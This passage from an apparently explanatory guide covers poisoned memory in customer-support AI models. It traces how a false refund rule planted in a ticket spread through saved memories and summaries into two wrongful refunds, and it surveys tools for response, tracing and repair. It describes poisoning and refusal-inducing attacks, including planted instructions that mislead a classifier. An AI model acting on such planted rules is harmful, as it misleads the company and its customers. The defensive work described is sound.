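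In the medical tests, indirect questions caused many of the failures. An assistant might refuse to repeat a deleted instruction, then confirm its contents when asked a yes-or-no question about them. The company's revocation test should therefore include yes-or-no questions.

GateMem grades only responses. A system that retrieves a forbidden fact and then refuses to answer still passes, so the benchmark can miss forbidden data that reaches the model's context. It also doesn't check whether deleted data remains in storage, for example as vectors on disk. Because the assistants had to work out permissions from conversation, the results are a better guide to chat memories than to files whose permissions a server can check directly.

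### Responding to a poisoned entry

Suppose Mei discovers on Monday, 9 November that the assistant has been applying Dana's refund rule. The company should work in this order:

1. **Preserve the logs**, including retrieval records, tool calls and a copy of the affected entries. Automatic deletion has to stop for these records, or evidence may expire during the investigation.
2. **Quarantine the entry** so that no search returns it, but keep its text for investigators. Open chats and saved answers may also contain it, so the company has to clear those too.
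3. **Find the author's other entries.** Dana may have made the same claim in another ticket, a chat or a comment.
4. **Trace every derived entry and every session that retrieved it.** Anything those sessions saved also needs checking, because it may contain copies of the planted text, as in MemoryDojo's experiments.
5. **Remove or rebuild the descendants.**
6. **Review the actions taken**, such as refunds and emails to customers.
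7. **Replay test questions**, including the one that revealed the problem, and inspect the contexts.

Quarantining Dana's ticket doesn't imply that she meant any harm. She may simply have misunderstood the policy.

### From one ticket to two refunds

In this case, the company hadn't yet installed a write gate. Dana filed her ticket on 2 November. The next day, the assistant saved her rule as a memory after Ravi's session, and a nightly program combined that memory with Ravi's note about the motor and a passage from the refund manual. Later that week, Ravi's assistant retrieved the memory and refunded Dana €180. Mei's assistant retrieved the summary and refunded another customer €240. The records show two chains:

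Ticket → memory → refund of €180

Ticket → memory → summary → refund of €240

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) defines the affected set as

C(F) = Reach(F)

where F is the set of invalid entries, and Reach follows every link from an entry to something made from it. Here F contains only the ticket. Following the links adds the memory, the summary and, if the graph includes actions, both refunds. Ravi's note and the manual stay out because they are sources of the summary, and nothing in them came from the ticket.

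Timing alone is a poor guide to whether poisoning affected an item. The cleaning guide that Ravi updated on 4 November is newer than the ticket but has no link to it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) requires a recorded dependency before it treats a later item as affected. Its method first collects more candidates than it needs and then narrows them down, which is sensible when missing an affected item could restart the problem.

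The right repair depends on the type of item, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, propose:

| Item | Repair |
|---|---|
| Dana's ticket | Keep it quarantined until a person has separated the real fault report from the false rule |
| Memory | Revoke it |
| Summary | Withdraw it and write a new one from Ravi's note and the manual |
| Refund of €180 | Check whether the real policy allowed it, and reverse it if appropriate and possible |
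| Refund of €240 | Do the same check, and record the loss if the company can't or shouldn't recover the money |

MEMOREPAIR withdraws all affected entries before rebuilding any of them. Otherwise, the nightly program could write a new summary while the false memory was still available. A rebuilt entry becomes searchable only after it passes validation and all its sources are valid.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases of corrupted shared memory and controls, using five models. MemTX completed between 76% and 96% of the cases correctly, depending on the model, and scored highest with four of the five. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it scored 75.6%, statistically tied with another method's 77.8%. In a separate test of 24 refund episodes, MemTX was the only method that never caused a harmful action with any model.

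In a harder set of cases, MemTX withdrew the bad entries from the longest chains but didn't always rebuild a correct one. When an agent in these tests copied private content into a shared summary without declaring its source, all nine methods failed every case with every model. This is another reason for the server, not the assistant, to record an entry's parents, based on what was in the context.

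### Rollback or selective removal

The company could instead restore a snapshot from 1 November, before Dana filed her ticket.

| | Rollback to a snapshot | Selective removal |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | A clean snapshot and the date of the first bad entry | A record of sources and derived entries |
| Removes | Everything added since the snapshot | The bad entry and its recorded descendants |
| Main risk | Lost work, and old permissions coming back | Copies that nobody linked to the source |
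| Effect on refunds | None | None |

If customers file 10,000 tickets a month and the assistant saves 200 memories a day, restoring a backup from seven days ago removes about 2,300 tickets and 1,400 memories to get rid of three entries. The loader can fetch the tickets again, leaving out Dana's, but the memories may be impossible to recreate. Rollback also fails if a planted entry is older than the company's oldest backup.

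Selective removal must also cover what the system derived from the original text. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) studied a knowledge graph, a network of facts that agents had extracted and combined. Deleting only the facts taken directly from a retracted source reduced the share of contaminated queries from 32.2% to 28.0%, because most of the damage was in derived links and summaries. With a stored record of what supported each item, software could process a retraction in 1 to 21 milliseconds on a graph of 24,381 items, without calling a model. The software can also use this record to keep conclusions that another source still supports.

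*memorywire* (2026) compared seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 poisoned entries. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of poison removed and the share of useful memory kept, multiplied by a measure of whether the poison does not return. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Removing everything from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64 out of 1.

No automatic procedure removed poison embedded in a legitimate entry from a trusted source while preserving the rest of the memory, because deleting the entry also destroys its useful content. The paper recommends human review for such entries. Dana's ticket poses a similar problem because it contains a real fault report as well as her false rule. Deleting everything from customers would remove the rule, but also every ticket Ravi needs.

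MAP-Graph takes a milder approach, tracing a memory back to its sources during retrieval and lowering the memory's trust score if it finds a poisoned one. This preserves useful entries, but even with a low score, the false rule may still enter Mei's context if few other entries match her question.

### Tracing a bad answer to a text

The company will often notice a wrong answer before it knows which entry caused it. The retrieval log narrows the search to the entries that were in the model's context for that answer. Tracing tools then estimate which of those entries produced it.

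*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics. It takes a question and its wrong answer, retrieves the five nearest texts, and asks an LLM whether each one is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the texts the LLM flags and searches again until it has found at least five harmless ones. In tests of three attacks on three datasets, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones.

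RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that make the system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, found that it missed 79% to 87% of the poisoned texts in one such attack, apparently because instructions in those texts misled the LLM classifying them. Most of the team had also worked on RAGForensics.

Their successor, RAGOrigin, works in three steps:

1. It divides the texts into groups of five, in order of similarity to the question, and asks the question with each group. It stops when at least half the groups tested fail to reproduce the wrong answer.
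2. It scores each text in those groups on its similarity to the question, on how well it helps a small model predict the question, and on how likely it makes the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
3. It splits the texts into two clusters by score and flags the higher one.

In the main tests of nine attacks on five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most 1% of poisoned ones. Removing the flagged texts reduced the success rate of every attack to 1% or less. With RAGForensics instead, the four refusal attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time. Tracing one answer with RAGOrigin took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees.

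Both tools return whole texts. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) look for the responsible words within a text. Their system, RAGCharacter, logs the exact passages in the prompt. After a bad answer, it hides suspected phrases one at a time and reruns the question to check whether the answer changes. This could help someone remove the false rule from Dana's ticket without losing the fault report. The method works only if the company can recover the text exactly as the model received it, so the log needs version numbers as well as entry IDs, and the store has to keep old versions for a while.

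Both Zhang papers assume that users report wrong answers honestly. If Dana reported a correct refund answer as wrong, RAGForensics could flag the real manual, because it doesn't check whether a text is true. Someone who knows the policy should confirm the error before anyone deletes anything. A wrong answer may also come from the model itself. RAGForensics can check for this by removing the flagged texts and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, poisoning probably didn't cause it.

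A tracing tool also finds only the text that influenced the answer, which for Mei's €240 refund would be the summary. Tracing the summary back to Dana's ticket requires a record of the summary's sources.

### What nobody can reconstruct later

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that summarising can destroy the links between entries that a cleanup would follow. If the company never recorded these links, it can search for similar wording and compare dates, but neither method proves that one entry came from another.

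| Missing record | What the company can't establish | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Author and submitter | Whose other entries to inspect | Check the logins in the ticket system |
| Parent entries | Which summaries repeat the claim in other words | Rebuild every summary written since the ticket arrived |
| Retrieval log | Which sessions received the entry | Treat every refund answer since then as suspect |
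| Link between context and action | Whether a refund relied on the entry | Review every refund since then |
| Old versions | What the entry said when the model received it | Look in backups, if any remain |

Cleaning up without records takes far more work than keeping them would have. If the assistant issues 30 refunds a day and there is no retrieval log, Mei would have to review all 210 refunds from the week before she noticed the problem, instead of two. She could then find out which refunds broke the policy, but not which of those Dana's ticket had caused.
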